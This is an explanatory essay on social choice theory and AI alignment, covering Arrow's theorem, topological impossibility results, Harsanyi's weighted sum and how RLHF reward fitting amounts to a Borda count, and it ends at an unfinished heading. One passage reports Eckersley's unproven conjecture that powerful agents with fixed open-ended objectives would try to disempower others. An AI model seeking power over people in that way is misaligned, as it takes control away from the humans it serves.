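# Combining several stakeholders' preferences into one target: can it be both diverse and consensual?

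## The question and the terms it needs

Preference aggregation means combining the preferences of several people or groups into one collective decision. An electorate does it when it chooses a mayor, a committee when it ranks applicants, and an AI developer when it trains one model on the judgments of many people. The field that studies it, social choice theory, began in 18th-century France with Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, and the American economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern form in the 1950s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, most researchers in the field now study the trade-offs involved in finding a satisfactory procedure.

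One of these trade-offs arises when people who disagree must share a single decision. Each person usually wants the decision to reflect their own values and also to be one that everybody can live with. Can one decision do both, and keep doing both over time? An example with five people is enough to show the difficulty.

### Five stakeholders and three options

Five stakeholders face three options, A, B and C. Three of them value A at 10, C at 4 and B at 0. The other two value B at 10, C at 4 and A at 0. *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (2020) takes the archetypal group decision to be a problem of this general kind, in which factions have different favourites but might all agree on another option.

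| Decision | Value to each of the three | Value to each of the two | Total | Value to the worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 20 | 4 |
| Lottery: A 60%, B 40% | 6 | 4 | 26 | 4 |

A has the highest total, with 30 points against 20 for each of the others, but it gives the two nothing. Someone who judges a decision by the worst-off stakeholder's score would choose C, because A and B each leave somebody with 0. Under C, each of the three gets 6 points fewer than under A.

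The five could also hold a lottery by writing their favourites on slips of paper and drawing one. The draw picks A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, so each of A's three supporters can expect 0.6 × 10 = 6 and each of B's two supporters 0.4 × 10 = 4. A's supporters can expect more than they would get from C, and B's supporters can expect no less.

These are only expected values, and once the slip is drawn, somebody gets 0. That is a serious drawback if the five are deciding where to put the only hospital. It matters less for a system that answers the same question thousands of times, since about 60% of its answers would follow A and 40% would follow B.

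The example is also hard because all five value the compromise, C, at only 4. If they all valued it at 7, C would have the highest total (35) and be best for the worst-off, and everyone would prefer it to the lottery.

Both the total and the worst-off criterion compare one person's points with another's. If the two stakeholders used a longer scale and reported 20 for B, 8 for C and 0 for A, the totals would become 30 for A, 40 for B and 28 for C, and B would win although nobody's ranking had changed. Arrow held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", while the economist Amartya Sen defended such comparisons for a planner who ranks alternatives by social welfare. Comparing C with the lottery does not require interpersonal comparisons. On the longer scale, the two stakeholders expect 0.4 × 20 = 8 from the lottery and get 8 from C, so the lottery remains at least as good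 for everyone.

### Profiles, rules and targets

A *profile* lists each stakeholder's preferences, which may be rankings or, as above, numbers. An *aggregation rule* is a function that takes a profile and returns a *target*. The target may be one option, a ranking, a reward function (a score for every possible output of a model) or a probability distribution over outputs. It need not be the same kind of object that people judged. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, point out that people may compare single responses while the rule returns a distribution over responses. The 60/40 lottery is a target of this kind. They add that language models already respond with some randomness, and that always giving the same answer to a controversial question may be unfair.

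A rule must cover every admissible profile, including those that never occur, so the number of possible rules is enormous. Five people who vote between two options without abstaining can produce 2⁵ = 32 profiles. For each profile, the result can be either option or a tie, so there are 3³² possible rules, nearly two quadrillion.

Theorists narrow the set of possible rules by stating conditions. A rule satisfies *anonymity* if swapping the stakeholders' names does not change the target. The target then depends only on how many votes each side gets, from 0 to 5, which leaves 3⁶ = 729 rules. Anonymity prevents a rule from favouring a particular person, but it does not protect a minority. In the example, the total is an anonymous rule, and the two stakeholders in the minority still end up with nothing.

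A target is *Pareto efficient* if no alternative is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. If A, B and C are the only options, all three are Pareto efficient, because switching from any one to another makes someone worse off. C is no longer efficient once lotteries are available, because the 60/40 lottery is better for three people and worse for none. With only two options, Pareto efficiency amounts to respecting a unanimous preference.

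Several familiar rules can satisfy such basic conditions and still disagree. Conitzer and colleagues give a case with 23 voters:

- 4 voters rank A over B over C
- 4 rank A over C over B
- 9 rank B over C over A
- 4 rank C over A over B
- 2 rank C over B over A

The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. The ranked-pairs method uses head-to-head majorities, which conflict here, and discards the narrowest, so B wins. The same ballots elect C, A or B depending on the method, which is why Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, calls the choice of method a value judgment.

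### Choosing a rule when people respond to it

So far we have assumed that the stakeholders' values are known. In practice people report their own values, and they may misreport them to change the result. Suppose the five agree to choose the option with the highest reported total. One of the two who value B at 10 can claim to value it at 21. B's total then rises to 31, B beats A, and that person gets 10 instead of the 0 they would have got by reporting honestly. A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences, so choosing by the highest reported total is not strategyproof.

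*Mechanism design* is the part of economics concerned with choosing rules for people who will respond to them. In his Nobel lecture, *Mechanism Design*, Maskin (2007) calls it the "engineering" side of economic theory. Most theory predicts the results of existing institutions, whereas a mechanism designer starts with a desired result and asks whether any institution would produce it. This is hard because the designer does not know what people want, and the people who do know have their own aims.

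Maskin illustrates this with an energy authority that must pick one source of energy for two consumers, Alice and Bob. The authority wants a source that each of them ranks first or second. There are two possible states of the world. Alice and Bob know which one holds, but the authority does not.

| Rank | Alice, state 1 | Bob, state 1 | Alice, state 2 | Bob, state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | gas | nuclear | nuclear | oil |
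| 2 | oil | oil | gas | gas |
| 3 | coal | coal | coal | coal |
| 4 | nuclear | gas | oil | nuclear |

The right answer is oil in state 1 and gas in state 2. The authority could ask Alice and Bob which state holds and toss a coin if their answers differ. But Alice prefers gas to oil in both states, so she would always report state 2. Bob prefers oil to gas in both, so he would always report state 1. The authority would toss a coin every time and be wrong half the time.

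Instead of asking Alice and Bob, Maskin has them make simultaneous choices, Alice between "top" and "bottom" and Bob between "left" and "right". Top and left lead to oil, top and right to coal, bottom and left to nuclear power, and bottom and right to gas. In state 1, Bob does better with left whatever Alice does. Alice can work this out, so she chooses top because she prefers oil to nuclear power. In state 2, Alice does better with bottom whatever Bob does, so Bob chooses right because he prefers gas to nuclear power. The authority therefore gets oil in state 1 and gas in state 2, even though it doesn't know the state and neither Alice nor Bob shares its goal.

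This is weaker than strategyproofness, because Alice in state 1 has to predict what Bob will do. It is an example of what economists call incentive compatibility, meaning that people who pursue their own interests produce the result the designer wanted.

### How the question reached AI

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of outputs, and the developer fits a reward function to their choices, then trains the model further to produce outputs with high reward. When people disagree, fitting one reward function to all their choices aggregates their preferences, even if the developer doesn't intend it to.

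The usual bridge between rewards and choices is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If output x has reward r(x) and output y has reward r(y), then

P(x chosen over y) = exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y))))

Only the gap between the two rewards matters, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing. If the rewards are equal, each output has a 50% chance of being chosen. If x's reward is higher by ln 4, about 1.39, the fraction is 4 / (4 + 1), so x has an 80% chance. Because each output has a single reward, the model cannot represent circular preferences. If x usually beats y and y usually beats z, then x must usually beat z.

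In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) use this formula to study what happens when a developer and the public take turns filtering a model's outputs and the developer keeps retraining the model on what is left. To extend the formula to larger pools, they add a term to the denominator for each further output. For example, an output with reward ln 4 has a 4 in 6 chance of being chosen from a pool that also contains two outputs with reward 0. They list the assumptions that preferences are independent and transitive among the limitations of their analysis.

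In their conclusion they write that "a single, stable, and diverse alignment may be a contradiction in terms", and they urge the field to design for pluralism instead of consensus. This tentative claim extends well beyond the two-party process they analysed. Two months later, the same four researchers studied a related process that filters with several reward functions. The title of that paper, *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026), suggests some disagreement with the earlier, gloomier view. *Pluralistic Alignment in Recursive Retraining of Generative Models* (Falahati, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, brings both settings together and treats alignment as a mechanism design problem, in which the way preferences enter the process is itself a design choice.

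### What "diverse", "consensual" and "stable" can mean

Whether the phrase "contradiction in terms" is right depends on how the terms are defined. A target is *diverse* if it gives lasting weight to options that only some stakeholders favour. In the five-stakeholder example, the 60/40 lottery is diverse. A is not, and neither is C, which contains nothing that either group wanted most. The word "lasting" matters when a process repeats, because an option may start with plenty of weight and have almost none after many rounds.

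A target is *consensual* if every stakeholder accepts it, but acceptance can mean different things. On the strictest reading, all stakeholders must share a first choice. The five stakeholders do not, so no target of theirs could be consensual in this sense.

A weaker reading requires only that nobody vetoes the target. If each stakeholder vetoes whatever is worth 0 to them, C is the only single option left. The energy authority applied a similar test when it looked for an option that was everyone's first or second choice, and that test would also give the five C.

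People may also accept a procedure or a lottery without liking every result it can produce. In *Some chance for consensus*, Heitzig and Simmons (2010) describe a vote in which everyone submits a "consensus" ballot and a "fall-back" ballot. If all the consensus ballots name the same option, that option wins. Otherwise, a randomly drawn fall-back ballot decides. For the five stakeholders, the fall-back amounts to the 60/40 lottery, and the three have no reason to name C because C is worth 4 to them and the lottery is worth 6.

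Acceptance of this kind always depends on the alternative. The three gain from the lottery if the alternative is C, but if it is a majority vote, which would give them A, the lottery leaves each of them 4 points worse off, and they might well refuse it.

*Stable* also has several meanings. It can mean that the target does not cycle. A group cycles if one majority prefers x to y, another prefers y to z and a third prefers z to x, so a majority always prefers another option to whichever one is in place. The five do not have this problem because A beats both B and C by three votes to two.

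It can mean that the target does not jump when preferences change slightly. Choosing by the highest total does badly on this measure. If the two each valued B at 14.9, B's total would be 29.8 and A would still win with 30. If they each valued B at 15.1, its total would be 30.2 and the decision would switch entirely from A to B.

When a process repeats, stability can mean that the result does not depend on where the process began. Falahati and colleagues use the word in this sense in *The Alignment Game*. Suppose the five may replace the current option only if all of them agree. If they start with A, the three block every change. If they start with B, the two do. If they start with C, each group blocks the other's favourite. The target never cycles, but it is always the option they started with.

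Two people can therefore give opposite answers about the same five stakeholders, depending on what they mean by "consensual". Someone who means that everyone shares a first choice will say that no target is both diverse and consensual. Someone who means that everyone consents to a fair lottery can cite the 60/40 draw as a target that is both, provided the three stakeholders in the majority do not insist on a majority vote.

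## Three voters and no ranking: Arrow's theorem and the problem of continuity

Majority voting gave the five stakeholders a clear winner, even though it left two of them with nothing. Sometimes it gives no winner at all, and three voters with three options are enough for this to happen:

- Voter 1 ranks X over Y over Z
- Voter 2 ranks Y over Z over X
- Voter 3 ranks Z over X over Y

Voters 1 and 3 prefer X to Y, voters 1 and 2 prefer Y to Z, and voters 2 and 3 prefer Z to X. Each voter has a consistent ranking, but the majorities form a cycle. Whichever option the group picks, two of the three voters prefer another. Condorcet discovered this "paradox of voting" in 1785.

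If the group votes on one pair first and then puts the winner against the remaining option, the order of the votes decides the result, so whoever sets the order can choose the winner. Starting with X against Y leads to Z, starting with Y against Z leads to X, and starting with Z against X leads to Y.

We could call the result a three-way tie, since each option has one first, one second and one third place, but this causes trouble on other profiles if the ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two. Suppose voter 2 switches to Y over X over Z, voter 3 switches to X over Z over Y, and voter 1 changes nothing. Nobody has changed how they rank X against Y or Y against Z, so both pairs should still be tied. X and Z must then be tied as well, even though all three voters now prefer X to Z.

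### What Arrow proved

Condorcet and his successors studied particular voting methods one by one. Kenneth Arrow instead wrote down the properties that a good method should have and asked which methods have them. He used only rankings, since he rejected comparisons of utility between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in what is now their standard form:

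- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule returns a target for every possible profile of rankings, including rankings with ties. Three people can rank three options in 13³ = 2,197 ways.
- *Social ordering*: the target is always a complete and transitive ranking, possibly with ties. It compares every pair of options, and if it puts x at least as high as y and y at least as high as z, it puts x at least as high as z.
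- *Unanimity*: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the target puts x above y.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the target's ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x and y.
- *No dictator*: there is no person whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.

Arrow's theorem is that no rule for a finite group satisfies all five conditions if there are at least three options. With two options, majority voting satisfies them. The ban on dictators is weak, because a rule that gave all the power to two people could satisfy it. Anonymity is much stronger, so for a group of two or more the theorem also excludes every anonymous rule that meets the other four conditions.

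### A proof with a pivotal voter

The proof shows that any rule satisfying the first four conditions has a dictator. This version follows *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Geanakoplos, 2005).

If every voter puts Y either first or last, the group ranking must also put Y first or last, even if the voters are evenly split. To see why, suppose the group ranking put Y in between, with X at least as high as Y and Y at least as high as Z. Now let every voter move Z above X. By unrestricted domain, the rule must still return a ranking. Y is at one end of every ballot, so the move doesn't change how anyone ranks Y against X or Z. By independence, the group ranking still puts X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z. By transitivity, it puts X at least as high as Z. But every voter now prefers Z to X, so by unanimity the group ranking must put Z above X, which is a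 contradiction.

Next, start with Y last on every ballot. Unanimity puts Y last in the group ranking. The voters then move Y from last to first, one voter at a time. Once all of them have, unanimity puts Y first. At every stage Y is at one end of each ballot, so it can never be in the middle of the group ranking. It must therefore jump from last to first when one particular voter, called the pivot, moves it.

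The pivot decides between X and Z. Suppose that the pivot ranks X over Y over Z, that everyone who moved before the pivot has Y first, and that everyone after the pivot has Y last. The other voters may rank X and Z however they like. Everyone compares X and Y as they did just before the pivot moved Y, when the group ranked Y last, so by independence the group ranks X above Y. Everyone compares Y and Z as they did just after the pivot moved Y, when the group ranked Y first, so by independence the group ranks Y above Z. By transitivity, the group ranks X above Z, regardless of how the other voters rank the two. By independence again, the group ranks X above Z whenever the pivot does, wherever people put Y.

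That leaves the pairs that include Y. If we repeat the argument with Z in the role of Y, we find a voter who decides between X and Y. That voter must be the pivot, because the group's ranking of X and Y changed when the pivot moved Y and no other ballot changed. The same reasoning covers Y and Z, so the pivot is a dictator.

Relaxing transitivity helps little. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that if only the group's strict preferences have to be transitive, and not its ties, every rule that meets Arrow's other conditions gives one or more people a veto each.

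### When a small change reverses the target

A target that never cycles may still jump when someone's preferences change slightly. If the options are separate, such as two sites for a hospital, some jumps are unavoidable because there is nothing between them. But if the options vary by degrees, we might hope for a *continuous* rule, under which small enough changes in the profile cause only small changes in the target.

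Suppose two people must decide how to change a city's spending on parks and roads. On a chart with parks on one axis and roads on the other, each person wants to move in some direction from the current budget, so we can describe each preference as an angle. A simple rule is to set the target midway between the two directions, going the shorter way round the circle. If one person wants 0° and the other wants 179°, the target is 89.5°. If the second person shifts by just 2°, to 181°, the shorter way round is on the opposite side, and the target almost reverses, to 270.5°.

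No other rule avoids the problem if it is anonymous and respects unanimity, meaning that when both people want the same direction, the target is that direction. Suppose a continuous rule of this kind existed, and let both people's preferred directions turn together through a full circle. By unanimity, the target makes one full turn with them.

If they instead turn one after the other, the target must still make one full turn in total, because we can change the joint turn gradually into the two separate turns, and the number of turns is a whole number, which cannot change gradually. By anonymity, each person's turn must contribute equally, so each contributes half a turn. But once one person has gone all the way round, both are back where they started, so the target must be too, whereas half a turn would leave it pointing the opposite way.

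Chichilnisky (1980), in *Social choice and the topology of spaces of preferences*, traced part of the social choice paradox to the shape of spaces of preferences. She proved that on certain spaces, the simplest being the circle, no rule is continuous, anonymous and respectful of unanimity. Chichilnisky (1986), in *Topological Complexity of Manifolds of Preferences*, found the same obstacle in a much larger space of smooth preferences. Her 1980 theorem does not use independence, and its unanimity condition is weaker than Arrow's because it applies only when people agree about everything.

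Chichilnisky and Heal (1983), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for a resolution of the social choice paradox*, identified when such rules exist. The space of preferences must be *contractible*, meaning we can shrink it continuously to a point without leaving it. A line segment and a filled disc are contractible, but a circle is not. Weinberger (2001), in *On the Topological Social Choice Problem*, confirmed that the condition is necessary for connected spaces that are finite in a certain technical sense, even if the rule needs to work only for one fixed number of people. He also found exceptions among infinitely complicated spaces.

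It is less clear that fairness requires continuity. A dictatorship is continuous, and so is another bad rule, averaging the two people's angles when nobody ever wants exactly 0°. Without 0°, the directions form a line from 0° to 360°, which is contractible, and the average satisfies all three conditions. But if one person wants 10° and the other 350°, they are only 20° apart, and their average is 180°, nearly opposite to what both want.

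A jump in direction may also matter less than it seems. Suppose the two people average their wishes, each represented by an arrow of length 1. When the angle between the arrows is 179° and when it is 181°, the averages point in nearly opposite directions, but each is only about 0.009 long, so the budget hardly moves in either case. This rule is continuous because it can return an arrow of length zero, which is not a point on the circle.

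What counts as a small change also depends on how the theorist measures distance between preferences, and preferences limited to a finite list of rankings cannot change gradually. Economists have argued over whether continuous or discrete models suit social choice better, and *Social choice and the closed convergence topology* answers several critics on this point. Continuity makes most sense as protection against errors. If a developer estimates people's preferences from noisy data, a slight mistake should not reverse the decision.

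### The median voter

One way out of Arrow's theorem is to give up unrestricted domain. Preferences are *single-peaked* if we can arrange the options along a line so that each person has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three bears sharing a pot of porridge. Papa ranks hot over warm over cold, Mama ranks cold over warm over hot, and Baby ranks warm over hot over cold. Warm beats both hot and cold by two votes to one, and hot beats cold, so the majority preferences don't form a cycle.

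Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with single-peaked preferences and an odd number of voters, majority voting always produces a ranking, and the median voter's favourite comes first. For an even number of voters, adding a fixed "phantom" ballot restores the result. Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that Condorcet's profile is not single-peaked on any line. Each option in it is somebody's last choice, which single-peaked preferences rule out for the middle of three options.

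Single-peakedness is also connected with continuity. Chichilnisky and Heal describe contractibility as a generalisation of single-peakedness, and *Social choice and the closed convergence topology* covers spaces of preferences with a unique peak, which are contractible.

The bears' result looks like a compromise only because Baby likes warm porridge. The five stakeholders also have single-peaked preferences when the options are ordered A, C, B. Three of the five have their peak at A, so the median is A, and the two who favour B get an option they value at 0. The median depends on the order of the options but not on how much anyone loses. When people disagree about several things at once, the options may not fit on a single line. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that deliberation can bring people's preferences closer to being single-peaked without making them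 agree on what is best.

### Using more information about each option

Another way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result is to drop independence. According to Conitzer and colleagues, the general lesson of the research that followed Arrow is that a rule based on rankings can avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes only if its ranking of two options depends partly on how voters rank other options. The Borda count does this by using each option's position on every ballot.

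There are good reasons to give up independence. In the American presidential election of 2000, voters' opinions of Ralph Nader were "irrelevant" in Arrow's sense to the choice between George W. Bush and Al Gore, even though Nader was on the ballot. The economist Marc Fleurbaey has also shown that independence can prevent a rule from taking envy into account. Ann envies Bob his share of some fruit if she prefers a division in which they swap baskets to the current one. A rule that satisfies independence cannot use that preference when it compares the current division with a third one.

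Without independence, adding or removing an option can change the order of the others, and voters can exploit this. A voter whose favourite is in a close race can rank its main rival last. Keeping independence would not guarantee honest voting either because, by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, some opportunity for manipulation is almost unavoidable.

People can also grade the options, for example as good, acceptable or terrible. With an odd number of people, ranking options by their median grade satisfies versions of all Arrow's conditions, since a grade for one option doesn't depend on the other options. But this works only if people mean roughly the same thing by each grade. If one person's "acceptable" may be another's "good", the grades contain no more usable information than rankings do, and a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies.

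### Harsanyi's weighted sum

A further possibility is to measure how strongly people prefer one option to another. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi considered people who choose among lotteries by expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. He supposed that the group's preferences also follow expected utility, and that whenever everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the group is too. He proved that the group's utility W must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, apart from a constant:

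W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

If two lotteries give every person the same expected utility, the group must be indifferent between them, so W can depend only on the list of individual expected utilities. Mixing two lotteries half and half averages each person's expected utilities, and it must average W in the same way. The same holds for any other proportions, so W must be a weighted sum of the individual expected utilities plus a constant. If the group must also prefer whatever is better for someone and worse for nobody, the weights can all be positive.

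The theorem does not determine the weights. Only their relative sizes matter, so choosing fair weights requires comparing one person's gains with another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Amartya Sen's finding that, without such comparisons, an Arrow-style impossibility remains even if we measure the strength of each person's preferences.

For the five stakeholders, the weights determine the winner. If each of the three has a weight of 1 and each of the two has a weight of w, A scores 30, B scores 20w and C scores 12 + 8w. A wins if w is below 1.5, and B wins if it is above 1.5. C does not win at any positive weight. The 60/40 lottery scores 18 + 8w, which matches A and B when w is exactly 1.5 and is otherwise below the better of the two. A lottery's weighted sum is the average of its outcomes' sums, so it can never exceed the highest of them. In 1967 the economist Peter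 Diamond objected on these grounds that Harsanyi's approach leaves out the fairness of giving everyone a chance.

Accounting for the intensity of preferences does not guarantee continuity either. In *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities and Cardinal Preferences*, Chichilnisky shows that with finitely many choices, no continuous and anonymous rule for combining cardinal preferences respects unanimity. With infinitely many choices, rules meeting all three conditions exist, but each is a limit of rules that do not respect unanimity.

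### Mishra's argument about human feedback

These theorems predate modern AI by decades. In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) applies Arrow's theorem to reinforcement learning from human feedback. He treats the people who judge outputs as voters and stretches of conversation with the model as options. He concludes that "there is no unique voting protocol" that can align AI systems universally through democratic processes, and recommends that developers disclose the voting rule they use.

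His own example shows why disclosure would be useful. Of the judges, 30% rank three options in the order 1, 2, 3, while 45% rank them 2, 3, 1 and 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. Option 2 has the most first places, but if we eliminate option 3 and transfer its votes, option 1 wins by 55% to 45%. (Mishra's text swaps these two results.) The preferences form a Condorcet cycle, since 55% prefer 1 to 2, 75% prefer 2 to 3 and 70% prefer 3 to 1.

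Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions, not that there is "no unique rule." Many rules meet four of them. Developers who use different rules may well get different models from the same judgments, because these rules can give different results, but an industry could still agree on one of them.

Mishra also uses a 1970 theorem by Sen, which shows that no rule can respect unanimity on every profile and also always give at least two people the final say over some private matter of their own. In Sen's example, retold in Stanford, either Prude or Lewd or nobody will read a book. Prude would most like nobody to read it, and would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, and would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If Prude decides about his own reading, nobody reading it beats Prude reading it. If Lewd decides about his, Lewd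 reading it beats nobody reading it. But both would rather have Prude read it than Lewd, so the three comparisons form a cycle.

Mishra replaces the book with three statements about a political party: that it is fascist, that it is not fascist, and that its agenda is too complicated to classify. One judge ranks "complicated" over "fascist" over "not fascist". The other ranks "not fascist" over "complicated" over "fascist". These rankings do not produce the inconsistency that Mishra finds, because the judges disagree about "fascist" and "not fascist", so no unanimous preference completes the cycle. Choosing "not fascist" respects both private choices that Mishra describes, and no alternative is better for both judges.

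Sen's theorem is sound, but it is too weak to support Mishra's conclusion that any system trained on human feedback will be misaligned with every user in some dimension. It guarantees a conflict only for some preference profile, and that conflict need not harm every user. His proposal to build separate models for groups with shared values would reduce some conflicts by giving up the single shared target.

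### Eckersley's argument for uncertain objectives

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, draws on population ethics, which asks how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people, and on impossibility theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. He does not rely on Arrow's theorem, and thinks the constraints behind it "may not apply to AI systems". The constraints he names are that people's preferences cannot be compared and that incentive compatibility is required. AI designers may indeed have more information than rankings, but incentive compatibility is not one of Arrow's conditions.

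One of these theorems starts with a small population of very happy people. Making them happier and adding many people whose lives are barely worth living does not make the outcome worse. If enough people are added, sharing welfare equally at a low level is at least as good, and then raising everyone's welfare slightly is better still. But the result is a huge population whose lives are barely worth living, and many people hold that some small, very happy population is at least as good. These four judgments form a cycle, so no ranking can satisfy them all.

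Eckersley thinks that letting a system learn its objective from human feedback will not help if the result is still a complete ranking of outcomes. He proposes that systems making high-stakes decisions should have uncertain objectives. The system might leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, in which case at least two comparisons in any such cycle must remain undecided. Or it might assign probabilities to different rankings. Every ranking violates at least one of the n comparisons in a cycle, so the comparisons' probabilities of being violated add up to at least 1, and at least one comparison has a probability of 1/n or more.

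Condorcet's voters illustrate Eckersley's bound. If we give each voter's ranking a probability of one third, X is above Y with probability 2/3, as is Y above Z and Z above X. The majority preferences still conflict, but uncertainty spreads the failures evenly. Each preference fails one time in three, which is the lowest maximum failure rate the bound allows.

The system still has to act, and Eckersley suggests that it could choose at random among the actions that are sufficiently likely to be best, or ask for human supervision unless one action is ahead by some margin. He also conjectures that powerful agents with open-ended objectives and no uncertainty about them will almost always try to disempower others, while agents with uncertain objectives generally will not. He proves neither claim, and the cycle of populations does not establish them. The cycle also does not show that a fixed group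 of people choosing a shared target must face one.

### From every profile to one particular group

Applying Arrow's theorem to AI also requires deciding what the options are. Conitzer and colleagues observe that if the options are all possible settings of a model's parameters, nobody could rank them. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) also gives this as a reason classical results have been hard to apply.

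The setting in *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) is closer to that of a developer, who sees only a sample of people's opinions on a sample of issues. Qiu proves versions of Arrow's theorem for this setting and finds that the impossibility depends on a cyclic structure in the set of permitted results. When every issue is a yes-or-no choice, majority voting on a large enough sample matches the whole population's opinions almost as well as possible.

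Even where Arrow's theorem applies, it shows only that any rule that must handle every profile violates at least one of its conditions. It does not identify a profile for which every target is bad. If each of three voters picked at random one of the six rankings without ties, only 12 of the 216 possible profiles, or about 5.6%, would produce a majority cycle. A group whose preferences are already known does not need a rule that can handle all the other profiles. A developer who has to fix a rule before learning what users want is closer to the position Arrow described.

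The five stakeholders cannot all accept the majority's choice, even though their preferences contain no cycle. Condorcet's three voters do have a cycle, but they may still easily find a target that all of them accept. If each voter values their first choice at 10, their second at 9 and their third at 8, and accepts anything worth at least 5, then all three options are acceptable to everyone. If the values are instead 10, 1 and 0, each option is unacceptable to two of the three voters, and even an equal lottery over the options is worth only about 3.7 to each. The rankings are the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only rankings cannot distinguish them.

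## One reward model trained on everyone's comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback fits one reward function to everyone's pooled choices. It usually collects even less information than full rankings, because the people giving feedback, called annotators, only mark the better of two responses to the same prompt.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that this method treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. That is reasonable if everyone is trying to judge the same thing and sometimes makes mistakes. But even trained annotators often disagree. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites disagreement rates of 23% and 37% from two earlier projects. When people want different things, fitting one reward model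 to their comparisons settles the disagreement by a particular voting rule.

### Why the fitted rewards follow the Borda count

To find the rule, take a single prompt and suppose that the developer has unlimited comparisons and can give each output any reward at all. Let P(x, y) be the share of annotators who prefer output x to output y, and let σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)), so that the Bradley–Terry model predicts this share as σ(r(x) − r(y)). The developer picks the rewards that minimise

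loss = − average over random pairs of P(x, y) · ln σ(r(x) − r(y))

The loss is small when the rewards assign high probability to the choices that people made. Now change the reward of x slightly and leave the others alone. If x wins more often than the rewards predict, raising r(x) reduces the loss. If x wins less often than they predict, lowering r(x) reduces it. At the best fit neither change helps, so for every output x

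average over y of P(x, y) = average over y of σ(r(x) − r(y))

The left side is the chance that x beats a random competitor, which is x's Borda score on a scale from 0 to 1. The right side is the same increasing function of r(x) for every output. One output therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo derived the central equation in 1929 while working on how to rank tournament players, and several others rediscovered it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell restated the result for human feedback in 2024. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, note that developers can end up with a Borda count even when they mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

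### Five people and a fourth option

Suppose the five stakeholders from the first section get a fourth option, D, which resembles C but which everyone likes a little less. Three people now rank A, C, D, B and two rank B, C, D, A. First to fourth place earn 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, which gives the following results.

| Option | Borda points | Chance of beating a random competitor | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
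| C | 10 | 67% | 0.54 |
| A | 9 | 60% | 0.32 |
| B | 6 | 40% | −0.32 |
| D | 5 | 33% | −0.54 |

C gets the highest reward, although it is nobody's first choice. The fitted rewards predict that people will choose C over A 55% of the time, but three of the five prefer A, so the true figure is 40%. The error arises because four rewards cannot reproduce all six pairwise percentages, and C's reward is raised by the fact that everyone prefers it to D.

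Halpern and colleagues describe this as a preference for breadth of acceptability over depth of support. They also report the classic criticism that a bland option everyone tolerates can beat a distinctive one that some people love and others hate. Whether C is a good compromise or a bland one depends on how much people value it, which neither comparisons nor rankings record.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) objects that the rule can override a majority. In its example, two people rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. Red wins with 7 points to blue's 6, even though three of the five people like blue best, which the paper calls counterintuitive. The result is easier to defend if a consensual target means one that nobody vetoes, because two people rank blue last and nobody ranks red last.

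If D is removed, the points become 6 for A, 5 for C and 4 for B, so A wins. This is harder to defend, because nobody has changed their mind about A and C, and D was never a serious candidate, since all five people prefer C to it. The Borda count avoids Arrow's theorem because it allows this failure of independence.

In an election, the candidates are at least fixed before the vote, whereas a language model's candidates are whatever outputs the developer happened to sample. If A, B and C are equally common in the sample, C scores highest when D makes up more than one seventh of the outputs, and A scores highest when D makes up less. The developer could therefore change the winner by sampling more or fewer copies of D, an option that nobody should choose.

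Near-duplicates cause a similar problem, because a model can word one answer in many ways. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, who give less weight to outputs that resemble many others, so that adding another paraphrase barely changes the rewards. Their guarantee assumes that people judge similar outputs similarly, and somebody still has to decide which outputs count as similar.

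Data preparation can also change the rule. Many developers reduce the judgments on each pair to a single label, the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, the fitted reward model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks outputs by the number of majority contests they win. In the example, A wins all three of its contests and C wins only two, so A comes first. A step meant to remove noise can therefore replace the compromise with the majority's choice.

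### Why optimisation favours a single output

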